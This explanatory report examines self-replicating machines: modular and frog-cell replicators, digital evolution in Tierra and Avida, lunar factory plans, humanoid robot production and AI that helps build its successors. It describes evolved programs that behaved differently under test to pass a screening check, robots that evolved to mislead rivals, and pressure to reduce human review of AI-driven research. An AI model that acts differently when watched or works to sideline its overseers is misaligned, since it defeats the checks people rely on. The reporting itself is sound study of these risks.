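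*Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2025) describes a later robot of this type, a modular inchworm that can hand a block to another robot. Passing blocks helps with building structures, but building a robot is a different task.

### Frog cells that gather other cells

Living material has so far gone through more rounds of this kind of copying than robots have. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, took cells from early frog embryos and let them form balls of about 3,000 cells. The balls grew cilia, tiny beating hairs that made them swim. In a dish with tens of thousands of loose cells, the balls pushed some of the cells into piles. Piles of about 50 or more cells grew their own cilia over several days and began to swim, and the team then gave them fresh loose cells to push together.

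The offspring were usually smaller than their parents and made smaller piles, so replication stopped after two generations at most. The team then used an evolutionary algorithm to test other parent shapes in simulation. It produced a ball with a wedge-shaped mouth, like Pac-Man, which swept up cells more effectively. Real clusters cut into this shape replicated for up to four generations.

The offspring rounded up into balls again instead of inheriting the new shape. A designer had improved the founders, but the benefit lasted only a few generations.

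Critics have objected that the clusters are pieces of tissue that embryologists have long known as animal caps, and are neither robots nor engineered. Blackiston, replying in *Biological Robots*, grants that the objection has merit but considers it a narrow view of the work. The choice of parts matters more for the lunar argument, because a frog cell is far more complex than any of the robots' modules. The parents only pushed the loose cells, which did most of the construction themselves by sticking together and growing cilia.

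### *Robotic Budding*

Hod Lipson, who led the Cornell work, later moved to Columbia University, where his group developed robots that grow by taking in modules. *Robot metabolism* (Wyder et al., 2025) describes robots made of magnetic bars that can lengthen and shorten. Separate bars joined into flat shapes and then into a tetrahedron. A tetrahedron that picked up another bar to use as a walking stick moved downhill about two-thirds faster. The process always produced one larger robot, so it was growth rather than replication.

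In October 2026 the group added the missing step, separation. In *Robotic Budding*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a module from two triangular segments connected by two motorised joints. Each module has its own battery and a small computer, and five magnets in each end let it attach to any other module. Three modules make a body the group calls a trilobite, and five make a seal with a pair of rear flippers.

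To reproduce, the seal went through these stages:

1. The group scattered five spare modules around it. An operator watched the robot and steered it to each one in turn, using three commands: step forward, turn left and turn right. The magnets caught when the modules were close enough.
2. The parent was now attached to five new modules lying flat, which folded up into the shape of a second seal.
3. The operator sent one command that started a stored sequence of movements. Parent and offspring pulled against each other until the magnets between them gave way, while the magnets within each body held.
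4. The operator drove the offspring through several turns to show that it could move by itself.

The trilobite did the same with three spare modules. The group calls this budding because the parent keeps all its original modules and the offspring consists entirely of new ones. They express this as an index, σ, the share of modules that end up on the expected side:

σ = (original modules in the parent + new modules in the offspring) / 2n,

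where n is the number of modules in one body. Both robots score 1. A Cornell tower, which gives its own top cube to the copy, would score (3 + 3)/8, or 0.75, once it had replaced that cube. The index records where the modules went and is no guide to how well the copy works. The group also requires parent and offspring to have the same pattern of connections, but they point out that a flat, unfolded seal would pass that test too.

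*Robotic Budding* improves on the Cornell cubes in three ways. The spare modules lay loose on the floor instead of at feeding stations, the robots carried their own power, and one module design produced two different bodies, each of which could make another like itself. However, the Cornell robot followed a stored program, while the Columbia robots needed a person to find the modules, choose the route and judge by eye whether each module had attached. In that respect they resemble the remote-controlled student robots of 2002. By Lee and Chirikjian's rule, they are replicating but not self-replicating.

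Zhang and colleagues report one successful run for each body, which is too few to tell how often the process works. The seal has to complete five dockings, a fold and a separation. If each of these seven operations succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the whole process would succeed about 48 per cent of the time, and the trilobite's five-operation process about 59 per cent. The 90 per cent rate is only an illustration, but it shows why one success is weak evidence that the process could repeat for many generations.

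No one has yet tested whether the offspring of Columbia's robots can reproduce. An offspring has the same hardware as its parent, so it probably could if given the same operator and more spare modules. But NASA's fertility test was meant to check exactly this.

These robots are further still from the first step of the lunar argument, in which robots build more robots with little or nothing from Earth. Each new seal uses ten motors, five computers, five batteries and 50 magnets, all made by people. If seals tripled in number for 13 generations, as in Ellery's example, they would need about eight million modules from a factory. The robots make none of their own components, so they have no production closure. They also don't copy a blueprint, because the spare modules already contain their software and the operator plans how the parent collects them.

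Zhang and colleagues intend to replace the operator with sensors and automatic control, run many more trials and test a second generation. If they succeeded, they would complete most of NASA's first stage but none of the later ones.

### The demonstrations compared

Nobody has scored all these machines on one scale, so the table ranks them roughly by how finished their parts were, starting with the most finished. Except for the frog cells and RepRap, the "generations" column counts only the copying that researchers have described, and the robots might be capable of more.

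| Demonstration | What people supplied | What guided the assembly | Generations of copies | Inherited variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog-cell clusters (2021) | Living cells | Undirected swimming | Up to 2, or 4 with reshaped founders | None shown; the new shape was lost |
| *Robotic Budding* (2026) | 3 or 5 complete modules | A human operator, then stored movements | 1 | None |
| Cornell cubes (2005) | Cubes with a motor and the full program | A stored program | 1 | None |
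| Lego robot (2003) | 4 parts, including a programmed controller | A stored program and lines on the floor | 1 | None |
| MIT assembler (2022) | Blocks, joints, grippers and control units | A central computer | Simulated only | None |
| Lee and Chirikjian (2007) | 6 simple parts | The robot, in partly arranged surroundings | 1 | None reported |
| RepRap (from 2008) | Plastic filament, motors, electronics and metal parts | People | Many | Yes, through files that people edit |

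One of these machines makes parts and others assemble themselves, but none does both. Jones and Straub propose combining the two abilities by teaming a printer with robotic arms. They expect processors to remain a limit, because the equipment that makes them is too large and expensive to take along.

Lipson told Science News Explores that runaway replication is not a concern as long as people have to make the parts. People have to make the parts for every machine in the table, and would still have to however good the robots became at assembly. He added that later robots might build parts from materials that other robots had collected, and that people would then have to make sure the robots' values matched their own.

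## Evolution experiments: what happens when copies vary

Except for RepRap, whose files people edit, none of the laboratory robots passed on differences to their copies. So they provide no evidence about the later steps of the lunar argument, in which inherited differences accumulate until people lose control. The best evidence comes from computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors, because they can run for thousands of generations while researchers record every change.

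### Parasites in Tierra

Tierra is a simulated computer with room for about 60,000 instructions. Its creator, the ecologist Thomas Ray, described it in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) and *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. Ray started each run with one 80-instruction program that only copied itself. It located the markers at its beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a block of memory of that size, copied itself there and set the copy running. Once programs filled 80 per cent of the memory, Tierra began deleting them, mostly the older ones and those that had made many errors.

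Tierra flipped one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions the programs copied, and one bit somewhere in memory for every 10,000 instructions they ran. It did not score the programs, so a variant spread only if its descendants got more memory and processor time than their neighbours.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. A full memory held about 375 of the original programs, and each needed about 800 instructions to copy itself, so this was only about ten generations. One kind of parasite arose when a single flipped bit turned the marker for a program's copying routine into the marker for the program's end. The mutant therefore calculated its length as 45 instructions and left the copying routine out of its offspring. The offspring could not reproduce alone, but Tierra let programs run, though not overwrite, their neighbours' code, so the offspring used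 the copying routine of any complete program nearby.

In the arms race that followed, programs of 79 instructions evolved resistance to the parasites, until a 51-instruction parasite overcame it. Other programs evolved that took over parasites' processors to copy themselves, which drove the parasites to extinction. Some of these programs' descendants could reproduce only next to others of their kind, and 27-instruction cheats then exploited them. This took about a billion instructions, or roughly 3,000 generations. In a separate, longer run, a program evolved that copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop instead of one, a technique human programmers also use. Ray found that programs could become 5.75 times as efficient within a few hours.

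On the Moon, a parasite might be a camp that has no workshop and orders its parts from its neighbours' workshops. It would need less material to found a daughter camp, so it could multiply faster than its neighbours. This could happen only if workshops accepted orders from other camps. Similarly, parasites could live in Tierra, though Ray did not design them, only because he let programs run each other's code.

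As in Tierra, parasites appeared among Barricelli's self-copying numbers in the 1950s. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) reports this and repeats some of the experiments. Some groups of numbers could also repair themselves. Evolution soon stopped producing anything new when the whole world followed one rule, but it went on for longer when different regions had different rules. Barricelli later had groups that competed for the same space play a simple game and let the winner reproduce, and their play improved over the generations. Replicators can therefore get better at a task that people set, provided that reproduction depends on it. Tierra's programs had no such task and improved only at copying themselves and exploiting one another.

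### Replicators that evolve poorly

Avida is a later system of the same kind, and most experiments with it also begin with a handwritten program. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) asked whether Avida's programs evolve so readily only because of how that first program was designed. They generated a billion random programs at each of three lengths and found 6 that could copy themselves at 8 instructions, 58 at 15 and 106 at 30. They then let each of these 170 programs evolve for 1,000 generations in populations of 3,600, with about one copying error in every ten births.

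Most of the programs more than doubled their fitness, measured as how fast they replicated. LaBar and colleagues call the 3 per cent or so that did not "evolutionarily sterile". Ellery and Eiben cite this study when they suggest that engineers might build a replicator that every mutation breaks. LaBar and colleagues describe such a program only as a possibility. Their sterile programs failed to double their fitness in the time allowed, which is a much weaker result.

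In a second test, the 58 replicators with 15 instructions evolved for 10,000 generations in an environment that rewarded nine logical operations with faster replication. Each evolved at least one operation in at least one of its ten runs. The hand-written program did worst, evolving any operations in only one of its ten runs. This is some evidence that designed machines evolve less readily than others, but it comes from a single design, which did still evolve.

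LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2015), in *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, divided random replicators into two classes and found that the class better at evolving faster replication was worse at evolving new abilities. So if a lunar machine's copying speed never improved in tests, engineers could not conclude that its behaviour would also stay the same.

Most of the longer replicators changed even when LaBar and colleagues set the error rate to zero, because their own instructions copied them wrongly, often producing offspring of a different length. Error-correcting codes would not prevent this kind of error on the Moon. If a fault in a camp's software dropped a page from the construction file before sending it, the codes would protect the shortened file in transit.

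### Replicators from random code

Replicators can also arise where nobody has put one. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a computer's memory with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes. Each byte either encoded one of ten simple instructions or, far more often, had no effect. In each round, the computer joined strings in random pairs, ran each pair as one program that could overwrite itself, and separated them again. It did not reward any result. In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, replicators took over within 16,000 rounds. Random mutation was unnecessary because the strings changed each other enough when they ran.

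The team concluded that interaction between programs was the main source of replicators. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), including two of the same researchers, revised this explanation. In *BFF*, they developed a test that could detect a single replicator before it spread. Interacting programs produced the first replicator after about 5 million programs on average, compared with 29 million for completely random strings. But random strings with a better mix of instructions needed only 94,000. Without interaction, however, a replicator could appear but not take over.

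Despite these results, a lunar factory is very unlikely to start copying itself by accident. In the 2024 work, no replicator ever appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, although one that the team wrote by hand spread quickly. The shortest they could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. If chance did not produce even 25 bytes in the right order, it will not produce the blueprint of a self-replicating factory, which NASA's group put at some 170 billion bits. Machines will copy themselves on the Moon only if a designer gives them most of what they need.

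### Short programs and long blueprints

Evolution in these systems looks inventive partly because the programs are so short that every small change can occur in a population. The table compares the number of possible single changes to a blueprint with the number that occurred. The rows for lunar machines use the billion-bit blueprint and the 13 generations from Ellery's example. All the figures are rough.

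| | Possible single changes | Changes that occur | Tries per possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra, up to the first parasites | 400 | A few hundred | About 1 |
| Avida, 15 instructions, 1,000 generations | 375 | 360,000 | About 1,000 |
| Lunar machines, 10⁻⁹ errors per bit | 1 billion | 1.6 million | About 1 in 600 |
| Lunar machines, 10⁻¹⁵ errors per bit | 1 billion | 1 or 2 | About 1 in 600 million |

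The parasite in Tierra arose when one particular bit flipped, which happened soon because the program had only 400 bits. A change that depended on one particular bit of a lunar blueprint would probably not occur within 13 generations. But some of the 1.6 million errors at the higher rate could be useful, since a longer blueprint has more places where a change could improve it. Adaptations that require many changes in the same line of descent would be much rarer. For example, one of the Tierra programs that captured parasites' processors differed from Ray's original by 19 instructions. On the Moon, each such change might take decades or centuries to spread before the next could build on it.

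### A screening test that stopped working

Engineers could try to control evolution by testing every new variant and destroying the dangerous ones. Charles Ofria, who wrote most of the programs that start Avida experiments, describes his similar attempt in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes.

To study how programs cope with high mutation rates, Ofria had to stop them from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, Avida paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, Avida deleted it. Replication rates stayed level at first but later began to rise.

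Programs had evolved that stopped replicating when they received the test environment's inputs, which were always the same. They passed the test and then replicated quickly in the normal environment. Ofria changed the test so that its inputs varied randomly, as they did in the normal environment. This helped, but programs then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. A program that did a task half the time had an even chance of passing. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and deleting any program that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

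Avida deleted the fast replicators that it could detect, so the only fast ones left were those it could not detect. None of these programs had to understand the test for this to happen. Suppose inspectors on the Moon watched each new camp for its first month and shut down any that kept too much metal for its own growth. A camp with a software fault that delayed this behaviour until the second month would pass, and so would its descendants. Ofria's solution suggests that inspectors should keep comparing each line of camps with its ancestors for as long as the line operates. They would still catch some camps only after those camps had started keeping too much metal.

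The story shows that a screen can fail in this way, but not how often screens fail. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising results, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers whose screening worked as planned had nothing surprising to submit. The account also omits the number of runs and the number of generations before replication rates rose. Lunar machines that make few copying errors might never produce a variant that could pass a test it should fail during their whole programme.

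### Robots that evolved under supervision

Robots have evolved too, but people or their software have always chosen which designs to build. In 2000, Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack used a computer to evolve simulated bodies made of bars and motors, along with the networks that controlled them. Their program kept the designs that moved furthest. A 3D printer then made the bodies for a few of these designs, and people fitted the motors. *More Recent Developments* lists the project among "human-in-the-loop" systems, which automate only part of the process.

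Eiben's EvoSphere is a plan to evolve physical robots in three places. In a birth clinic, machines would build new robots by combining the blueprints of earlier robots. Each robot would then go to a nursery to learn to control its body. Those that learned well enough would enter an arena, where only robots that did a job defined by people could reproduce. One production centre would build every robot, so operators could halt reproduction.

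Physical robots can still surprise the people who set the goal. Lehman and colleagues describe experiments by Sara Mitri's team with groups of small wheeled robots, some real and some simulated. The robots scored points for finding food and avoiding poison, and each had a blue light that the others could see. When they competed, some evolved to shine the light beside poison, attracting rivals that had evolved to treat blue as a sign of food. Others found food and then drove behind it, where their rivals could not see the light. The researchers' software still decided which controllers to copy, but its scoring rule gave no points for misleading rivals.

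*Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025), from a group at Northwestern University, describes robots built from modules that each have their own power, computer, sensors and motor. An algorithm searched for good ways to combine the modules, and engineers bolted them together by hand. Howard reported in *This terrifying, AI-designed robot will never stop chasing you* (2026) that the robots can run, turn themselves over and find new ways to move after losing a limb. Sam Kriegman, who leads the project, called this "survival of the fittest – accelerated by computers and made real". Survival here meant that the algorithm kept a robot's design, and none of the robots built another.

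*Machine Zygote* (Saad Saoud, 2026) examined how robots might inherit behaviour by simulating 640 offspring of four founders. Each founder had a blueprint of 102 numbers, and each offspring received a slightly altered mixture of two parents' numbers, which determined its controller. The controller could not learn, so any resemblance to the parents had to be inherited. Five of the six traits measured, including speed and turning, depended on both parents. Replacing one parent while keeping the same mutations altered these traits more than changing only the mutations did.

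Some offspring fell well outside the range of their parents' own lines. For one pair of founders, the speeds of 15 per cent of the mixed offspring did so, compared with 1.2 per cent of offspring with two copies of the same founder. Lunar camps that mixed their blueprints could therefore produce unexpected behaviour without a chance error. But Saad Saoud chose the founders, built no physical robots and applied no selection, so the study is evidence about inheritance, not about whether machines would improve.

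All these researchers could choose what to reward because the robots did not reproduce on their own. Ellery and Eiben considered building a similar score into self-replicating machines to steer their evolution. They doubt it would give people full control, and warn that partial control is worse than none because it creates an illusion of control. They did not test this, but Ofria's first two attempts to screen programs are examples of the problem.

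### Whether brittleness would prevent evolution

Lunar machines would probably not evolve much by accident, because random changes to engineered things usually do harm. Ray wrote that in ordinary machine code, the language that processors run directly, almost any mutation produces a program that does not work. People have released many computer viruses and worms, which copy themselves, but Ray did not expect any of them to evolve, and LaBar and colleagues still used viruses as an example of poor evolvability in 2015.

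Ray therefore designed Tierra's language to be less brittle. An ordinary processor with 32-bit instructions has about four billion possible instructions, but Tierra has only 32, all of them valid. An ordinary program also jumps to exact addresses in memory, so inserting one instruction can make every later address wrong. A Tierra program instead searches for the nearest matching marker, which it can still find if the code has moved. Tierra therefore shows how programs evolve once much of their brittleness has been removed, not whether ordinary software, or a lunar factory designed in the ordinary way, would evolve similarly.

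But engineers also have reasons to make lunar machines less brittle. They might build the machines from modules so that robots could easily replace broken parts. If a digger's legs each had their own motor, battery and computer, a copying error that ruined one leg might leave the others working, and the digger could still bring in soil. Selection could then keep useful changes elsewhere in its blueprint. Modules with standard connections also make it more likely that a new arrangement of parts will work, as the Northwestern robots show.

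The form of the blueprint also affects how well a machine tolerates copying errors. A direct blueprint lists every part separately. If an error makes one of a digger's six wheels larger, the digger tilts. An indirect blueprint gives rules for building the machine, such as "make six wheels of this size, and make the axles to fit". The same error then enlarges all six wheels and adjusts the axles, and the digger probably still works. Ellery and Eiben note that blueprints based on growth rules tolerate mutations better than direct ones. Engineers might choose such rules simply because they shorten the file and let one design suit different sites.

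Learning can make a change in body useful when it would otherwise fail. A digger with longer legs and its parent's fixed control program might fall over, but if it could practise, as in Eiben's nursery, it might learn to use them. The longer legs would then last long enough for selection to act on them. If diggers also passed on what they had learned, their offspring could start with a controller that already suited the new body.

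Selection can favour designs that tolerate copying errors. Ellery and Eiben cite experiments in Avida in which, at high mutation rates, programs that tolerated errors replaced programs that replicated faster but broke more easily. A brittle lunar design might therefore become less brittle over many generations, if enough of its copies survived. If copying errors were very rare, selection for tolerance would be weak.

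Brittleness protects best against copying errors when machines are rigid, follow direct blueprints and cannot learn. Such machines would also be the hardest to keep working for years in an unfamiliar place. If designers made the machines more adaptable, they could compensate by copying the blueprints more accurately, because even a design that tolerates errors changes slowly when errors are rare.

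None of this applies to deliberate redesign, because a designer can change many parts together and test them before building anything. *Dalek* (Xie, 2026) describes a software agent based on von Neumann's scheme, in which a language model writes new abilities and a separate program checks them. Those that pass go into the agent's blueprint, and its descendants inherit them. The model can even rewrite the parts that build and copy the agent, where von Neumann expected random errors to be lethal.

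## Current practice: what AI systems and robot factories already do themselves

Dalek rewrites only software. A lunar camp that copied and improved itself would also have to dig, refine and build. The full process involves five jobs: designing a machine, obtaining the materials, making the parts, assembling them, and controlling the result. In late 2026, machines do much more of some of these jobs than of others.

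| Job | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | AI writes most of the code at some AI companies and plans experiments in AI research | Set the goals; design and test most physical machines |
| Materials | Driverless trucks haul ore in some mines on Earth | Run the mines and refineries; nobody has refined metal from lunar soil on the Moon |
| Parts | Automated tools cut, cast and print parts | Build and maintain the tools, and coordinate the suppliers |
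| Assembly | Industrial arms do repetitive work; humanoid robots are on trial lines | Much of the work that needs dexterous hands |
| Control | Robots walk, keep their balance and carry out short tasks alone | Supervise most long or unfamiliar jobs |

Machines have advanced furthest in design and control, which mostly involve processing information. They are much less able to supply their own materials and parts.

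### What Musk has said about the Moon

On SpaceX's first earnings call as a public company, on 4 August 2026, an analyst asked how robots fitted into the business. According to the company's transcript (SpaceX, 2026), Musk answered that robots would expand manufacturing on the Moon, which would make it possible to build a "mass accelerator" there, an electromagnetic launcher that throws cargo into space without rockets. If the Moon also produced solar panels and radiators, he thought the "intelligence launched to space" could reach a thousand times the economy of Earth, or perhaps a million times, but he did not explain how to compare intelligence with an economy. He said all this would come "faster than you think" but gave no date, cost or number of robots.

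The factories would make satellites that carry AI computers. According to SpaceX's regulatory filings, described in *‘Pure insanity’* (Gerut, 2026), the company plans to extract aluminium, titanium and silicon from lunar soil and bring chips and some other materials from Earth. The satellites correspond to von Neumann's D, the product that a replicator makes alongside copies of itself. Musk did not say on the call that the lunar robots would build more robots.

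Musk has come closer to saying so elsewhere. The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft ‘Von Neumann probe’* (2026) reports that in February he claimed Optimus, the humanoid robot made by his car company Tesla, would become the first "Von Neumann machine". In June, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase asked online whether SpaceX should build a self-replicating spacecraft. Musk replied that "a legion of Optimi combined with solar panels" would be the first von Neumann probe. The robots would supply labour and the panels energy, but they would still have to bring or build mines, refineries and the machines that make motors and chips. Musk didn't mention any of these in his one-sentence reply.

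SpaceX's lunar factory remains a stated intention, and the company is spending its money on other things. On the August call, its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, said its investment priorities were the Starship rocket, the next Starlink communications satellites and computing for AI. Capital spending that quarter was about $18.4 billion, of which $15.8 billion went on AI computing. The rest paid for Starship and launch sites, satellite production and ground stations. Starship, which would be essential to any lunar factory, already has funded work as a lunar lander for NASA. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told investors to expect a docking test with NASA's Orion capsule in 2027, then an uncrewed cargo mission to the Moon, and people on the surface in 2028.

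Outside opinion is mostly favourable, though much of it comes from people with ties to the company. Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science at Texas A&M University, told Kovac that manufacturing on the Moon was not ludicrous, and pointed to NASA's plan for a permanent base with a nuclear reactor by 2032. Jim Cantrell, an early SpaceX executive, told Gerut that Musk's plan was "pure insanity" but also "very feasible", and wondered whether he would live to see it. Jaret Matthews, who left SpaceX to found a company that makes lunar rovers, expects fully robotic factories that arrive in pieces. He warned that electrically charged dust jumps onto solar panels, and that one piece of equipment can be at about −180 °C on one side and above the boiling point of water on the other. Another former SpaceX engineer, Ryan Westerdahl, said that Musk is "usually off by a few years". They were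 all judging whether robots could run a factory on the Moon, which is much easier than making a factory that copies itself.

SpaceX may also have less reason to want self-replication than earlier planners did. It now puts about 2,500 tons into orbit each year, and Musk hopes Starship will raise this to more than a million. If all of that went towards the Moon, and landing one kilogram took four in orbit, as Metzger and colleagues estimated, SpaceX could land about 250,000 tons a year, roughly the mass of 2,500 of NASA's seed factories. At that capacity, sending robots might remain cheaper than making them there for a long time. But Starship is far from this target. In August, Shotwell still listed reaching orbit among the near-term goals for its latest version.

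### Robots that help to build robots

On Earth, robots have helped to build robots for decades. The Japanese manufacturer FANUC uses its own industrial arms to machine parts and assemble more arms, with few people on the factory floor. But people design the arms, buy the chips and raw metal, and repair the machines. The arms handle most of the mass that goes into each new arm, but the factory would stop within weeks without its suppliers.

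Humanoid robots have attracted more attention because they might be able to use tools and buildings made for people. Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids were shipped in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares two worldwide counts, 19,100 and more than 22,000, with a Chinese industry alliance's figure of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports a worldwide figure of nearly 25,000 from the market research firm IDC. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports the highest figure, more than 40,000 from China alone, which came from the head of a Chinese industry body. The counts may use different definitions of a humanoid.

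Growth is much less in doubt. IDC's figure is 5.3 times that of a year earlier, which means doubling about every five months. Of China's two largest makers, AgiBot had built a total of 20,000 humanoids by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), and Unitree about 18,000 by August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). Morgan Stanley, an investment bank, has raised its forecast for Chinese shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000, according to Liao's *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (2026). If the highest count for the first half is right, Chinese makers had shipped about four-fifths of the new forecast by the end of June.

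People and ordinary factory machines do nearly all the work of building humanoid robots, so the five-month doubling time is not evidence of self-replication. Adams and Lipson's measure of self-replication compares a future that contains the system with one that lacks it. If every humanoid now at work disappeared tomorrow, their makers would probably build almost as many next year, so the score, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two futures, would be close to zero. Leading manufacturers have put humanoids on trial factory lines, according to 廖, so the score may rise, but shipments alone would not be enough to tell whether it has.

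The supply chain accounts for much of the growth. *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes China's share of about 97 per cent to cheap hardware, strong state support and an extensive network of suppliers. AgiBot told Global Times that building a prototype and establishing supply chains, quality control and long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges". A lunar camp would have to reproduce the supplier network as well as the robots.

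Tesla's Optimus shows how hard it is to supply all the parts for a robot. Tesla announced in October that it had started making Optimus on a production line at its factory in Fremont, California. The line is designed for a million robots a year, but Tesla has not disclosed how many it has made. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that each robot has about 10,000 parts, and that Musk expects the weakest link in the supply chain to set the pace of production. If each part had a 99.99 per cent chance of arriving on time and in good condition, only 37 per cent of robots would have a complete set of sound parts at the first attempt. The same calculation applies to copying errors in a long blueprint.

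Hands are the hardest part of Tesla's Optimus robot to make, partly because they need custom gears that last. One Optimus would also need working hands to assemble another, so the problem affects both making parts and assembling them. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, also lists durability and AI as unsolved problems. Musk expects the production line to take at least a year to reach its full capacity of 20,000 robots a week.

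### How fast robots might double on Earth

Suppose robots could do all this work. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, tried to estimate how quickly they would then multiply. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), they describe three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, who become far more productive. Physical output might rise tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the human workers, and factories run by AI build more robots and more factories. Hadshar and Davidson estimate that the whole stock could double in about a year, and then faster as production becomes more efficient.
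3. Very small machines build things from the molecular scale up, and might eventually double in days or weeks.

The one-year figure for the second stage assumes that AI can already do all the mental work and that physical technology is no better than today's. A rough calculation shows why such a short time is not absurd. Suppose a robot costs $20,000, and nearly all of this ultimately pays for labour, in mines and offices as well as factories, at $20 an hour. Making the robot then takes about 1,000 hours of work. If the robot worked 20 hours a day as fast as a person, it could do that much in 50 days.

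But smelters, power stations and chip plants must double along with the robots, and they take more labour and much longer to build. This is why Forethought's estimate is nearer to a year than to 50 days. The estimate could most easily be wrong about these build times, because a chip plant takes years to build today and nobody knows how much of that time better planning and more workers could save.

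NASA's group also estimated a doubling time of one working year for its lunar seed, but the agreement means little because the two estimates have different starting points. Hadshar and Davidson start with all of Earth's industry, which already supplies every kind of part, while a lunar camp would start with only what had landed. The camp might double as fast as Forethought expects while rockets brought the parts that are hard to make, then fall far behind once it had to make them itself. The third stage would avoid many of these problems, but the machines it needs do not exist.

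### Robots that manage without a driver

The next test of control on the Moon is CADRE (Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration), a mission of three small rovers that NASA planned to launch in late 2026. *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves* (Kanjumba, 2026) describes how the rovers are meant to spend about two weeks mapping a patch of ground together. They will choose a leader, divide up the work and make a new plan when one of them runs low on charge, without anyone on Earth steering them or approving each turn. If the mission succeeds, it will be the first time NASA has run several rovers beyond Earth as a single autonomous system.

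CADRE is about coordination between rovers, which a group of digging robots would also need. The rovers won't mine anything or repair one another, and their two-week mission fits roughly within one period of lunar daylight, so they won't have to work through a night. Kanjumba argues that a lunar industry cannot grow easily if people must supervise every machine from Earth. The industry's builders would therefore want autonomy for ordinary commercial reasons, long before any machine could copy itself.

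On Earth, some robots already act alone in fast, unpredictable situations. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, announced in November that two of its humanoids had fought each other without human control, choosing from 12 to 20 moves. According to Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026), the fights have become duller since 2025 because the robots now rarely fall over. Staying upright after a punch is still a narrower task than finding out why a furnace has stopped.

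Unitree also wants robots to improve their own control software. Wang introduced the idea in August, and *王兴兴上市后首次公开演讲* (陈, 2026) describes a loop in which AI searches research papers, writes code, trains a controller in simulation, tries it on real robots and uses the results to begin again. *Китайские инженеры привьют роботам саморазвитие* (Российская газета, 2026) reports that in October Wang called this the company's most important initiative of the year and said he hoped it would speed up robot software development exponentially. He expects AI to take over most of the planning and debugging that engineers now do by hand.

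The announcement describes a system under development. TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* says the robots would be able to improve without input from human engineers. Wang has since conceded that automated self-improvement is progressing more slowly in robotics, including at Unitree, than in large AI models. A language model can generate data, train on it and measure the result entirely on a computer, whereas a robot has to move in real time and can break. Wang's solution is to use more robots, and he thinks Unitree could manage 10,000 for testing. If each practised 20 hours a day, together they would gain nearly 23 years of experience every day.

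Tesla similarly plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots for an "Optimus Academy", where they will practise tasks repeatedly. 胡 (2026), in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*, explains that Tesla's cars collect driving data as their owners drive, but Optimus has no such fleet to learn from. The robots will first learn from human examples and then by trial and error, both in simulation and in the real world.

In both plans, more robots produce more data, which should lead to a better controller for all of them. Unlike in blind selection, every robot can contribute to an improvement without reproducing. The plans cover how the robots move and work, while engineers design their bodies.

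### AI that designs its successors

AI is the most likely source of deliberate redesign, because it already does much of this kind of work on itself. Clark, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 458* that the company's AI, Claude, now produces most of Anthropic's code, and that employees increasingly spend their time checking its work. In one experiment, a single person set the initial directions for nine AI agents, which then carried out the research. Clark adds that people often slow the systems down, and that one of the largest tasks is working out how to get out of the way. A lunar company whose engineers approved each blueprint change would face the same pressure to reduce their role.

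Researchers must decide which experiments are worth doing, as well as write code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgment by giving Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent, kept the same throughout, ran the experiments. The study compared Claude's results with the best attempt at each problem from a group of 24 human experts. Claude used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently. By this measure, the efficiency of AI models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

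AI progress overall shows signs of speeding up. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the evaluation group METR (2026) used figures that OpenAI published for its own models to calculate that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Under the usual rules for how models improve with size and data, the decline would be expected to slow. The result doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from AI doing the research, because better ideas from people would affect loss in the same way.

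In May 2026, Clark gave a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Such a system would make a better version of itself when asked, without help. Clark has an interest in how the public sees Anthropic, and Axios described the company's warnings as partly "a positioning play". But the measurements since May fit his forecast better than they fit a slowdown.

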